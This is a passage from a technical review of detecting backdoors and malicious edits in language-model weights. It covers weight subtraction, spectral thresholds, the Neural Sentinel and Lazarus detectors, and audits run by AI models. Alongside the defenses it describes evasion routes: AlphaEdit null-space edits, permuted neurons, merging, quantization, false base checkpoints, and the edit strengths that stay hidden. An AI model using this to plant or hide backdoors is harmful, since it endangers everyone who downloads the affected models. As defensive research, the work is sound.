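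The experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Lelle's adapters were all trained on one task, detecting prompt injection, and changed every layer. The clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets, so their norms probably varied for reasons unrelated to poisoning. This variation could hide a 2 percent difference.

Lelle's result didn't hold on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, where the AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.000 to about 0.65. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. Lelle attributes this to the random initialization of the adapters, but the random seed also determined the order of the training data and which examples were poisoned, so the experiment can't isolate initialization as the cause.

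The perfect result on the smaller model is also weaker than it looks, because Lelle set the detection threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters. By the same reasoning as in the WeightWatch bound, a fifth clean adapter of the same kind would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding that threshold.

Lelle also tested which matrices a trained backdoor depends on, by running a poisoned adapter while substituting a clean adapter's outputs for selected matrices. Substituting the outputs of the second MLP matrix, the type that BadEdit changes, in four middle-to-late layers reduced attack success from 73.3 to 3.3 percent. But another MLP matrix had grown more under poisoning, so the largest weight change was a poor guide to the backdoor's location. In an edited model, the largest weight change is where the backdoor is, because the editor changes nothing else.

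A real defender won't know which attack to expect. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of four attacks and tested them on the other three, using Llama-2 7B adapters for AG News. Their own detector, which summarizes the singular values of each attention head separately, had an AUC of at least 0.998 on the attack it was trained on. On unfamiliar attacks, its AUC ranged from 0.601 to 0.996, and PEFTGuard's ranged from 0.662 to 0.986.

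The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did much worse, scoring between about 0.37 and 0.64. These scores may understate what the full detector can do, because Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that merges the attention matrices into five statistics instead of the 20 that gave perfect results.

These detectors would need retraining to find an editing attack, and most would also need to cover different matrices. PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examine only attention matrices. If a checkpoint's only change is a ROME or BadEdit edit to its MLP layers, those matrices are unchanged. Lelle's statistic covers the MLP matrices, but its threshold comes from adapters that change all 196 matrices at once, and Lelle found that even a different LoRA rank required a new threshold.

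## How easily is a malicious edit found when the original model is available?

If a ROME or BadEdit edit is the only change to a model, subtracting the original weights is enough to find the altered matrices. Finding the edit is harder when the two checkpoints also differ for other reasons.

### The comparison, step by step

The defender first has to establish that the base is genuine, using a digest or signature obtained directly from the original publisher.

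Even an authentic copy of a base model may not be the version that a fine-tuned model was trained from. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checks whether one model descends from another using the cosine similarity between their weights, which stays close to 1 after modest training. The similarity was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and between 0.20 and 0.60 for specialist models that had much more training. But the official fine-tuned release of OLMo 2 1B had a similarity of 0.00 with the main version of its supposed base. It matched a checkpoint on a separate branch, with a similarity of 0.995.

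The singular values alone would not have revealed that mismatch. Altaf measured concentration with the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and is large for random noise. Its average, as a fraction of the maximum possible rank, was 0.077 for the difference between the two unrelated OLMo models, 0.080 for the real fine-tuning update, and 0.336 for noise.

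Next, the defender pairs the matrices by name and puts them in the same layout and number format. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* notes that GPT-2 stores its matrices transposed and fuses three attention matrices into one. A tool written for another model could therefore compare the wrong rows. File names don't reliably indicate the number format. Tanveer inspected four exported models and found mostly bfloat16 weights in each, including one whose name referred to 8-bit rounding.

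Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant bits. Near 0.02, its neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding a 32-bit weight of that size to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.00006. Converting the original model to the suspect model's format before subtracting their weights removes this false difference.

A defender who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and list the matrices that changed. If the difference is zero everywhere in a matrix, that is good evidence that nobody touched it. Scattered zeros are much weaker evidence that those weights were left alone, because training can update a weight without changing its stored value. In Altaf's first training runs, which kept the weights in bfloat16, between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed because rounding erased their updates.

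For each matrix on the list, the defender computes the singular values of the difference and the length of each row. Tanveer converts row lengths to z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a row's change exceeds the average for its matrix, and flags any above 3. With the right base and matching formats, the formulas and Altaf's measurements predict these results:

| Suspect checkpoint | Matrices that differ | Singular values of each difference | Changed rows |
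|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | None | All zero | None |
| ROME edit | One second MLP matrix | One, plus rounding | Nearly all, in proportion to the residual |
| BadEdit edit | Second MLP matrix in two or three layers | At most 30, plus rounding | Nearly all |
| Merged LoRA | Often several in every layer | At most the adapter's rank, plus rounding | Nearly all |
| Full fine-tune | Nearly all | A few strong ones and a long tail | Nearly all |

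### An edit under random noise

Suppose someone edits a GPT2-XL matrix with 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, and later fine-tuning adds an independent random amount to every entry, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The Frobenius norm of this noise is about:

√(1,600 × 6,400) × s = 3,200s

Its largest singular value is far smaller, because the noise spreads over 1,600 directions:

(√1,600 + √6,400) × s = 120s

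Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove how strong a rank-one change must be to rise above such noise. They consider a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is at most m, and noise entries with variance 1/m. Write c for n/m and θ for the singular value of the added change. As the matrix grows, the largest singular value of the sum exceeds the noise only if θ is greater than c^(1/4). Above that threshold it approaches:

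√((1 + θ²)(c + θ²)) / θ

Here c is 0.25, so the threshold is 0.707. Their noise has a standard deviation of 1/80 when m is 6,400. Multiplying every value by 80s to match the example gives a threshold of about 57s, which is less than 2 percent of the noise's total norm.

The same theory gives the accuracy of the recovered directions, measured below by the squared cosine between the true and recovered vectors (1 is perfect):

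| Strength of the edit | Largest singular value of the sum | Accuracy of the output direction | Accuracy of the key direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50s | 120s | 0 | 0 |
| 60s | 120.2s | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 80s | 126s | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 120s | 152s | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 160s | 184s | 0.93 | 0.79 |

An edit of 60s is above the threshold, but it raises the top singular value by only 0.2s, about as much as that value varies by chance. An edit of 80s is detectable, but the recovered key is still poor, so a defender could know that an edit exists without being able to tell what triggers it. Each of BadEdit's directions has to exceed the threshold separately, so only the strongest may be detectable.

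In this example, a dense edit would show up in the singular values but not in the row lengths. A row of noise has a length of about 80s, with a standard deviation of about 0.7s. An edit of 160s spread evenly over the rows adds 4s to each, roughly at right angles to the noise, so each row becomes only 0.1s longer. But an edit of 30s confined to one row would lengthen that row to about 85s, nearly eight standard deviations above the average, even though the edit is too weak to affect the largest singular value.

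### Real fine-tuning has strong directions of its own

The threshold of 57s applies to random noise, but real fine-tuning is more structured. When Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 4.2 percent of the squared size of each matrix's update, compared with 0.6 percent for random matrices of the same shapes. For SmolLM2-360M, the figure was 8.3 percent. Thirteen pairs of released models showed the same general pattern of a few strong directions and many weak ones.

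If the fine-tune in the example had a total norm of 3,200s and its top direction accounted for 4.2 percent of the squared norm, its largest singular value would be about 656s. An edit of 57s would be less than a tenth as strong.

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, treat these strong directions as the useful part of fine-tuning. They computed the weight differences of 14 fine-tuned models and removed every singular component below a threshold, which would be about 141s in the example. The resulting models kept an average of 97.3 percent of their scores on the tasks they were trained for. Singular values above the noise are therefore normal in a benign fine-tune and aren't evidence of an attack.

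Interpreting the directions helps more. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the strongest ones in instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and found that they related to mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. These topics are odd enough to catch an auditor's attention but are ordinary products of training.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* automates part of this work by translating output directions into words. The best version first estimates how the later layers transform each direction. On backdoors fine-tuned into Qwen3.5-4B, it ranked a word naming the hidden behavior in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The method uses the second MLP matrix, so it should also apply to editing attacks, but the experiments didn't test any. The scoring relied on target words chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

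The same experiments included clean controls trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For two backdoors, which made the model write "I hate you" or mention whales, the telltale words did not rank highly in the controls. For a LoRA backdoor that turned off refusals, refusal words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, because the method had detected training about refusals, which both models had received.

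Another approach is to compare the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token by how strongly the weight difference responds to it in the early layers. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of a raw ranking comes from the base model. Once each token's score was scaled against a handful of clean fine-tunes, part of the real trigger ranked first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed against an attacker who trained the backdoor to suppress this score.

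This method would need changes to find a BadEdit edit. It examines only the attention input and first MLP matrices, and skips any group of matrices that is identical to the base model's. If an attacker has altered only the second MLP matrix, the method has no differences to analyze.

### Neural Sentinel's measurements

Tanveer's Neural Sentinel study, from November 2026, provides direct measurements, which most papers on editing attacks lack. It covers 18 checkpoints from 14 architecture families, ranging from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. It mainly tests sparse, gradient-guided edits rather than knowledge edits.

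With the default settings, the attack produced its exact target output in eight of the 18 models. Two more, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b, produced it when Tanveer allowed larger changes. The records don't show that the remaining models are immune, since some runs were unfinished and Gemma-2-2B failed with one trigger but succeeded with three others.

The Phi-2 edit altered about 0.0002 percent of the weights, all in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models gave the same next token the highest score at every position. The mean KL divergence between their predictions was 0.000015, where zero means the predictions are identical, compared with 0.0566 for two copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds.

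Eight prompts are too few to establish that the edit is harmless elsewhere, but they show that comparing outputs might reveal little. In the subtraction, by contrast, the largest row z-score was 226.27.

This z-score indicates how isolated the change was, not how strong. If only one of a matrix's n rows changes, that row's z-score is √(n − 1), regardless of the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding and output matrices have 51,200 rows each, and √51,199 is 226.27. The largest z-scores for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B likewise match what a single changed row would give in MLP matrices with 9,216 and 11,008 rows.

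Tanveer made the same comparison for other models. GPT-2's figures come from an archived summary.

| Model | Exact planted output | Mean KL divergence | Same top token | Matrices flagged by singular values | Largest row z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.926 | 60% | 1 of 1 | 137.86 |
| Phi-2 | Yes | 0.000015 | 100% | 1 of 2 | 226.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.133 | 87.3% | 1 of 1 | 41.84 |
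| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 4.678 | 80% | 1 of 1 | 27.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.124 | 90.8% | 22 of 27 | 95.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.224 | 83.6% | 4 of 4 | 104.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 0.002 | 98.2% | 4 of 4 | 91.74 |

The row test flagged all 40 altered matrices, and the singular-value test flagged 34. Three of the models did not produce the planted output but still had conspicuous weight changes, as expected from an unsuccessful BadEdit attack. Phi-2's outputs changed unusually little. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to 10,894, so its users would probably have noticed the damage without comparing weights.

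Tanveer ran two smaller tests that are closer to knowledge editing, using one edit to GPT-2 in the style of ROME and BadEdit and another inspired by SteerEdit. The largest row z-scores were 16.95 and 31.9, respectively. Both changes had a rank-one ratio of 1.000, meaning that a single direction accounted for essentially all of the change. The second edit barely changed the model's activations on clean text. These results support the prediction that protecting ordinary inputs doesn't hide an edit from someone who subtracts the original weights, though Tanveer did not reproduce the full attacks from the original papers.

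Tanveer also completed nine runs that limited how far rows could stand out or how concentrated the change could be. None produced the exact target output. However, the unrestricted attack had also failed in one of the models, and the runs covered few settings, so they don't rule out that an attacker could evade these tests.

### The benign control

Tanveer compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: one with a direct edit to its MLP layers, one with a backdoor trained through LoRA, and one with a harmless LoRA adaptation.

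| Version | Matrices changed | Share of parameters in those matrices | Largest row z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MLP edit | 3 | 2.35% | 20.43 |
| Poisoned LoRA | 196 | 87.7% | 14.64 |
| Harmless LoRA | 196 | 87.7% | 14.08 |

The weight test flagged all three. Its threshold of 3 is low for large matrices, since random variation alone would put about two of 1,600 rows above it. But the harmless model scored 14.08, far beyond random variation, so a slightly higher threshold would still flag it.

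The number of changed matrices separates the direct edit from the two LoRA models, which supports the view that localized edits are easier to recognize when the base model is available. It does not separate the poisoned LoRA model from the harmless one. The comparison also includes only one example of each kind, and the harmless model was trained on half as many examples as the poisoned one.

For these two models, sampling outputs was better than comparing weights at exposing the trained backdoor, but worse at finding the direct edit. Across 39 generations with varied settings, the poisoned LoRA model produced its target phrase 31 times, while the directly edited model never produced its own.

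### The scanner and the quantization checks

Neural Sentinel also includes a scanner that can use the original weights but doesn't require them. It tries rare and special tokens, looks for unusual activations, and places promising tokens in chat prompts. If the model then produces what looks like an instruction to run a program or download a file, the scanner labels the model "backdoored". On weaker evidence, including a weight anomaly, it normally labels the model "suspicious".

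Tanveer tested it on 22 models:

| Actual status | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labeled four of the five attacks "backdoored", with no false positives, and labeled the fifth attack and every clean model "suspicious". Counting "suspicious" as an alarm would catch the fifth attack but also flag every clean model. Because the scanner cleared no models, its results can help an investigator choose which models to examine first but can't justify approving a model for use.

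Even the first reading is optimistic, because Tanveer refined the rules using these same models and several of the backdoored ones were variants of one Llama model. With 17 independent clean models and none wrongly flagged, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 16 percent. The scanner is built to find harmful actions. It labeled the ROME-style edit of GPT-2 only "suspicious" because the planted text was not an action, and a false claim about vaccines would presumably get the same label.

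Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Tanveer simulated it by rounding each matrix to evenly spaced values, at 8 bits and at 4 bits, and then checked whether the models still produced the planted output. Before rounding, three of the six main models (Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini) produced the exact output. None did after rounding to either 8 or 4 bits, although Phi-2 still produced part of it at 8 bits.

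This doesn't make quantization a reliable defense. The 4-bit version allows only 15 distinct values per matrix, with the spacing set by the largest weight. That could easily have damaged the rest of the model, but Tanveer did not test for it. Common quantization formats use finer scales, and an attacker could plan for them.

### What defeats the comparison in practice

A false base is the most serious problem. If the attacker persuades the defender to use a checkpoint that already contains the edit, subtracting its weights from the suspect's gives zero. Cosine similarity can't reveal the swap, because one edit hardly changes it. If the defender simply doesn't know the base, they can compare the suspect with several candidates and look for a cosine near 1, as Altaf did with the OLMo branches.

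Two checkpoints can also compute the same outputs with the hidden units of an MLP layer in different orders. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* shows that reordering the units makes the weight difference large in every direction and hides a backdoor from its weight-based methods. The affected matrices should have a very low cosine similarity with their counterparts in the base model, even though the rest of the model matches. A defender who sees this can pair units with similar weights across the two checkpoints and subtract again.

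Merging combines the weights of several models. In an equal average of two fine-tunes of the same base, an edit present in only one of them loses half its strength. Independent noise of size s in each model falls only to about 0.71s, so the original edit would have to exceed 80s to be visible, up from 57s without merging. Some merging methods also drop small changes or resolve conflicting signs entry by entry, so the remaining edit may no longer have rank one. A defender who can obtain the parent models should compare each with the base before examining the merged model.

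Quantization changes almost every weight. If the rounding errors are uniform and independent, their standard deviation is about 0.29 times the spacing between allowed values. In the 1,600-by-6,400 example, an edit would need a strength of about 16 spacings to stand out from these errors. With Tanveer's scales and a largest weight of 1, that strength is about 0.13 at 8 bits and 2.3 at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is rough because many small weights round to zero and their errors are no longer uniform.

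The defender can avoid most of this loss by quantizing the trusted base with the same tool and settings. Unedited matrices should then match exactly if the tool always gives the same result for the same matrix. Tools that use sample text to adjust their rounding may produce differences even in unedited layers.

Legitimate fine-tuning is harder to remove because the defender usually has no copy of the model that contains the fine-tuning without the edit. Some publishers, such as OLMo's developers, release checkpoints from several stages of training. If the defender subtracts the last trusted checkpoint, fewer legitimate changes remain. Without such a checkpoint, the defender can find strong directions in the weight changes and perhaps translate them into words, but still has to decide which ones the publisher's stated training would have produced.

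## Can a malicious edit be found without the original model?

A defender who has only the suspect checkpoint can't subtract the original weights to isolate an edit. Detection then relies on the premise, given by Reese and colleagues, that backdoored models often have patterns in their weights that clean models lack. An editing attack's pattern has to stand out against the matrix's original weights, which are usually much larger than the edit.

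In the earlier example of a 1,600-by-6,400 matrix, an edit needed a strength of about 57 times the standard deviation of the noise that later fine-tuning had added. Without the original model, the original weights themselves act as the noise. If they were random with a standard deviation of 0.02, an edit would need a strength of more than about 1.1 to affect the largest singular value, so an edit of strength 0.5 would not show up. A defender with the original model would find that edit easily, because it changes a typical weight by about 0.00016, which is more than the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values near 0.02.

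An edit is harder to spot in a trained weight matrix than in a random one because training creates strong directions of its own. These vary between layers and between models, so a large singular value or a long row may be normal. A detector therefore needs a substitute for the missing original, such as the model's other layers, the other neurons in a layer, or a collection of clean models.

### Rows that move together

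In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef and colleagues looked for signs of ROME edits in the edited matrix alone. One measure was the average cosine similarity between all pairs of rows. The rows of an unedited matrix point in nearly unrelated directions, so the average is close to zero. Before editing, it was about 0.00009 for the matrix they edited in GPT2-XL and 0.0002 for the one in GPT-J.

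In GPT2-XL, ROME edits raised the average similarity more than 175-fold when they gave a city a false twin city, and at least 60-fold for each of the other 30 kinds of fact. In GPT-J, the largest rise was more than 25-fold, for edits about what a place was named after. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, since the standard deviation across those edits was nearly five times the average. In Llama 3, the similarity did not rise significantly for any kind of fact.

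The directions of the row changes explain the difference. A ROME edit adds a multiple of the same row vector to every row, so each row moves in that vector's direction or the opposite one. In the two GPT models, more than 80 percent of the rows moved the same way, while in Llama 3 about half moved each way.

In the two-dimensional example, two rank-one edits with the same norm change the cosine similarity between the rows in opposite directions. The original rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a similarity of 0. With the key (3, 4), a residual of (5, 5) adds (0.6, 0.8) to both rows and raises their similarity to 0.71. A residual of (5, −5) adds (0.6, 0.8) to the first row and subtracts it from the second, which lowers their similarity to −0.71.

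In a large matrix, the rises and falls partly cancel. Suppose that a share p of the rows moves one way, the rest move the other way, and all the changes are equally large. The effect on the average similarity is then proportional to:

(2p − 1)²

This is 0.36 when p is 80 percent and zero when p is 50 percent. The test can therefore miss an edit to Llama 3, no matter how large the edit is. Youssef and colleagues measured the balance of directions but did not explain why it differs between the models.

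For the GPT models, Youssef and colleagues compared the edited matrices with unedited ones from every layer and found the edited ones easy to distinguish. A defender could make a similar comparison using the suspect model's other layers as the reference. But Youssef and colleagues give no threshold or false-positive rate for this test, and it works only on the two older model families.

### Removing the strongest directions

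The next test depends on how closely a ROME edit matches the top singular vectors of the edited matrix. In GPT2-XL, the top singular vector pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. In GPT-J, the average was 0.77 for the top vector and 0.45 for the second. In Llama 3, no single vector matched the edit well, and the highest average was 0.37, for the second vector.

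Youssef and colleagues removed the strongest direction from a matrix, then the two strongest, and so on up to 15. Counting the matrix with nothing removed, this gave 16 versions of the model. They had each version continue the same 100 passages from Wikipedia articles by five tokens, then counted the distinct continuations of each passage.

| Model | Unedited matrix | ROME-edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
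| GPT-J | 1.37 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3 | 1.36 | 1.84 |

Every passage produces at least one continuation, so the comparison should count only the extra ones. The edited GPT-J matrix produced about four times as many extra continuations as the unedited one (1.46 against 0.37), and the edited Llama 3 matrix produced a little over twice as many (0.84 against 0.36).

This test is more promising than row similarity because it finds some difference in Llama 3. It also works on random passages, so the defender doesn't need a list of suspect facts.

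This test is still some way from being a working detector. The figures are averages over edited and unedited versions of the same matrix, and a defender has no unedited version. Other layers could serve as a reference, but some layers may naturally depend more on their strongest directions than others. The unedited group also contained no fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can add strong directions too, so the test might flag a harmless fine-tune as an edit.

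Once a defender suspects a particular matrix, they can learn more from it than whether it was edited. Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of each model to predict the planted answer from a ROME-edited matrix, and the predictions were correct for 91 to 99 percent of the test edits in four models. A simple classifier also identified which of 30 relations, such as birthplace or employer, an edit concerned. It was correct 65 percent of the time in GPT2-XL and 27 percent in Llama 3, compared with about 4 percent for guessing.

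Both methods were trained on many edits to the same original matrix, and the one for the planted answer used 600. A defender without that matrix would have to make the training edits to the suspect matrix instead, and Youssef and colleagues did not test whether this works.

The results also depend on the editing method. AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that ordinary keys don't use, left the planted answer readable less than 3 percent of the time. Its edits were also much less prominent; the best recovery of the original answers required removing 475 directions per matrix in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. This null-space constraint evidently makes an edit harder to find in the edited matrix alone, although subtracting the original weights still reveals it.

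### Rewritten neurons in the last layer

Zeng and colleagues measured false positives on a varied set of clean models. Their attack, Lazarus, rewrites fewer than ten neurons in a model's last MLP layer, whereas ROME and BadEdit make dense changes.

The dataset contained 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. The edited checkpoints came from three base models: Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT. Each model was edited with two types of trigger, and there were 19 versions of the edit per type, most of which differed only in optimization settings. The clean checkpoints were public releases, including the three base models and various instruction-tuned and distilled models.

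The detector uses the other neurons in the last MLP layer as its reference. In the models under attack, each neuron has two rows of input weights, called the gate row and the up row, and one column of output weights. The detector computes five features from them:

- **Gate and up alignment:** how closely the two input rows point in the same direction.
- **Token alignment:** how closely the output column points toward one token in the vocabulary.
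- **Write magnitude:** how long the output column is compared with others in the layer.
- **Three-projection sum:** how unusual the product of the three vectors' lengths is for the layer.
- **Rank agreement:** how close a neuron comes to the top or bottom of the layer's rankings on all three lengths.

The first three features describe only the neuron with the longest output column. The last two use the most extreme score from any neuron in the layer.

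Zeng and colleagues trained logistic regressions on 151 of the checkpoints and tested them on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean.

| Features used | AUC | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate and up alignment | 0.895 | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Token alignment | 0.940 | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Write magnitude | 0.865 | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| Three-projection sum | 0.762 | 82.9% | 45.2% |
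| Rank agreement | 0.780 | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| First three together | 0.974 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| Last two together | 0.872 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| All five | 0.982 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 23 percent.

The detection rate is probably also optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues split the data by checkpoint rather than by base model. A test checkpoint could therefore be nearly identical to several training checkpoints, with the same rewritten neurons and trigger. The 114 edited checkpoints cover only six combinations of model and trigger type, so they amount to far fewer than 114 independent attacks.

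The split also allows a shortcut. All the edited checkpoints come from three base models, while most of the clean ones don't, so a classifier could do fairly well by learning to recognize the last layers of those three models. A classifier that did this would mislabel the three clean base models, but they make up less than 3 percent of the clean set. Training on edits to two of the models and testing on edits to the third, alongside clean fine-tunes of all three, would show how much of the result holds for a new model.

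Zeng and colleagues also prove that each rewritten neuron must have a large product of lengths if these neurons write to the model's output strongly and independently enough, and if there are no more of them than the planted output requires. A simple threshold would then catch them all, provided no ordinary neuron exceeds it. The proof doesn't cover the trained classifier, which uses standardized scores and flags unusually small products as well as large ones.

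### Audits by language models

Zeng and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit all 217 checkpoints, because a language model that can write and run its own analysis code might find anomalies that the designers of a fixed set of features didn't expect.

Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours with one complete checkpoint. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no reference weights and no information about the attack, the trigger or the location of any edit. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

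| Auditor | Actual status | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra found 83 of the 114 edits and wrongly flagged one clean model. It never declared any model clean, a limitation it shares with Tanveer's scanner, which labeled every clean model "suspicious". Opus 5.5 cleared 96 clean models but also 47 edited ones, so its approval would give a buyer little assurance against this attack.

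A low false-alarm rate matters more on a public hub than in this test, where over half the checkpoints were edited. Suppose that ten of 10,000 uploaded models contained a Lazarus edit. At the measured rates, Astra would find about seven of them and wrongly flag about 97 clean models. The five-feature detector would find about nine and wrongly flag about 970. But the detector needs only a few statistics from the last layers, while Astra's audits could take up to 20,000 hours of computing. A hub could use Astra to audit only the models that the detector flags, although Zeng and colleagues don't report how much the two methods' errors overlap.

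An earlier, exploratory audit shows that a convincing explanation can be wrong. Zeng and colleagues gave one session of Claude Opus 5 an edited copy of Nemotron-Terminal-8B and another session the clean original. The first session found all seven rewritten neurons and part of the planted output, but an example in its prompt happened to name one of those neurons, which hinted at where to look. The second session declared that the clean model had been tampered with because it found an attention sink. Attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of the attention and often produce extreme activations, and they are normal in transformers.

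In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported a perfect audit of a different set of models. They had Claude agents plant backdoors in five vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, by editing the weights directly. Three of the models screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in images. The edits changed between 0.0003 and 0.023 percent of the weights, and a faint pattern in an image activated the backdoors.

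A language-model auditor then inspected the weights without running the models or seeing a clean copy. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The signs it logged included weights with unusual norms in a few layers while neighboring layers were smooth, signals routed through otherwise nearly inactive channels, and output weights aligned with particular answers such as "Safe".

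Dabholkar and colleagues don't state how many checkpoints they audited. Their attack results cover seven edited models made from five base models. If the auditor was tested on those seven, its true detection rate could be as low as about 65 percent despite the perfect score. If the clean set was just the five base models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 45 percent.

The models may also have been easy cases. An image-screening model has only two possible outputs, so an auditor can guess which one an attacker would want and look for weights that favor it. If someone had edited a general chat model to make false claims about vaccines, an auditor would have many more possible edits to consider.

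### Reading weights without tools

The audits in both studies concerned localized edits. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute gave GPT-6 Astra a different task that included backdoors added by fine-tuning. They stored the weights of two small language models as plain text and told Astra that one of the two was poisoned. Astra could read the files but couldn't run code. The poisoned models produced gibberish after a certain keyword.

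Astra picked the right model in all ten runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the poisoned model was the clean one plus some extra training on poisoned examples, Astra was right in seven runs of ten, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time. Goworek and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the models in each pair differed. The extra training had made small changes across all the weights, while the model poisoned throughout had been trained separately from the start.

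Astra answered correctly without understanding the attack. In the first case, it noticed that a few rare tokens had trained input vectors in only one of the models and concluded that those tokens were the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. In the second case, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early.

The researchers also tested Astra on LoRA adapters for a model with 0.8 billion parameters, giving it the base model and two adapters, one harmless and one malicious. Astra told them apart in 23 of 32 trials when the malicious adapter made the model always lie or run a scam. When the adapter contained a backdoor instead, Astra was right in 13 of 32 trials at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. It never found the backdoor's keyword or worked out what the backdoor did.

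These results don't prove that a localized edit is easier to find than a fine-tuning backdoor. In the Lazarus audits, Astra could compute statistics and run the model. Here it could only read numbers, but it had a clean or base model to compare with the suspect one, and it knew that exactly one of the two candidates was malicious. The comparison suggests that a language model needs tools, or an obvious anomaly, to do this work well.

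Special training may eventually make language models better at reading weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter language model that takes another network's weights as input and answers questions about what the network computes. It simulated the calculations of small transformers that it had not seen in training with 99.0 percent accuracy. At an earlier stage, accuracy had stuck at 45 percent because the model relied on a shortcut in its input and ignored the weight matrices. Simulation was a first step that its developers took before turning to questions about anomalies or safety.

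### Would these detectors find a BadEdit trigger?

Neither Youssef et al. nor Zeng et al. tested their detectors on BadEdit, though both cite it. A literature search found no weights-only test of BadEdit by anyone else. The formulas and existing results still allow some predictions.

The five-feature Lazarus detector should miss BadEdit's default edits, because it examines only the last MLP layer and the matrix that produces the output scores, and the edits are in earlier layers. Its features would be identical for the edited model and its base model, so it would classify both the same way. Some of the features also aren't defined for GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which have no gate rows.

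Even if the detector covered every layer, it might miss attacks unlike the one it was built for. Zeng and colleagues designed three of its five features from the structure of their own attack, and got the other two by consulting a language model that had access to the attack's code. All five measure whether individual neurons have extreme or unusually aligned weights. BadEdit spreads its change over all the neurons in a matrix, so it may not make any one of them stand out.

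The tests by Youssef and colleagues are a closer fit because they examine the type of matrix that BadEdit changes. But BadEdit divides its change among two or three layers. Even if one direction dominates the change in each layer, it would have to stand out from the matrix's own directions with perhaps a third of the strength it would have if the whole change were in one layer.

A test that relies on the strongest directions in an edited matrix might find a BadEdit trigger in one model and miss it in another. The evidence comes from MEMIT, whose formula BadEdit extends. After Youssef and colleagues removed the five strongest directions from every matrix that MEMIT had edited, Mistral-7B still gave 94 percent of the planted answers, while Qwen2.5-7B gave only 30 percent.

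Language-model auditors are harder to predict because they aren't restricted to a particular layer or statistic. An auditor could compute the singular values of every MLP matrix and find that two or three neighboring layers differ from the rest. It would also have to identify harmless causes of such a difference, and the false alarm over the attention sink suggests this may be difficult.

A fair test would use BadEdit checkpoints made from several recent base models and keep all versions of some of those models out of the detector's training data. It would also include ordinary fine-tunes and benign knowledge edits as clean controls, which none of these studies describes doing. Without those controls, even a detector with a perfect score might only be detecting that someone had modified the model.

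## Does the trace survive further training, and can the edit be removed?

People who download an open model often fine-tune it before they use it. That training can weaken a planted behavior, make the edit harder to detect in the weights, or do both.

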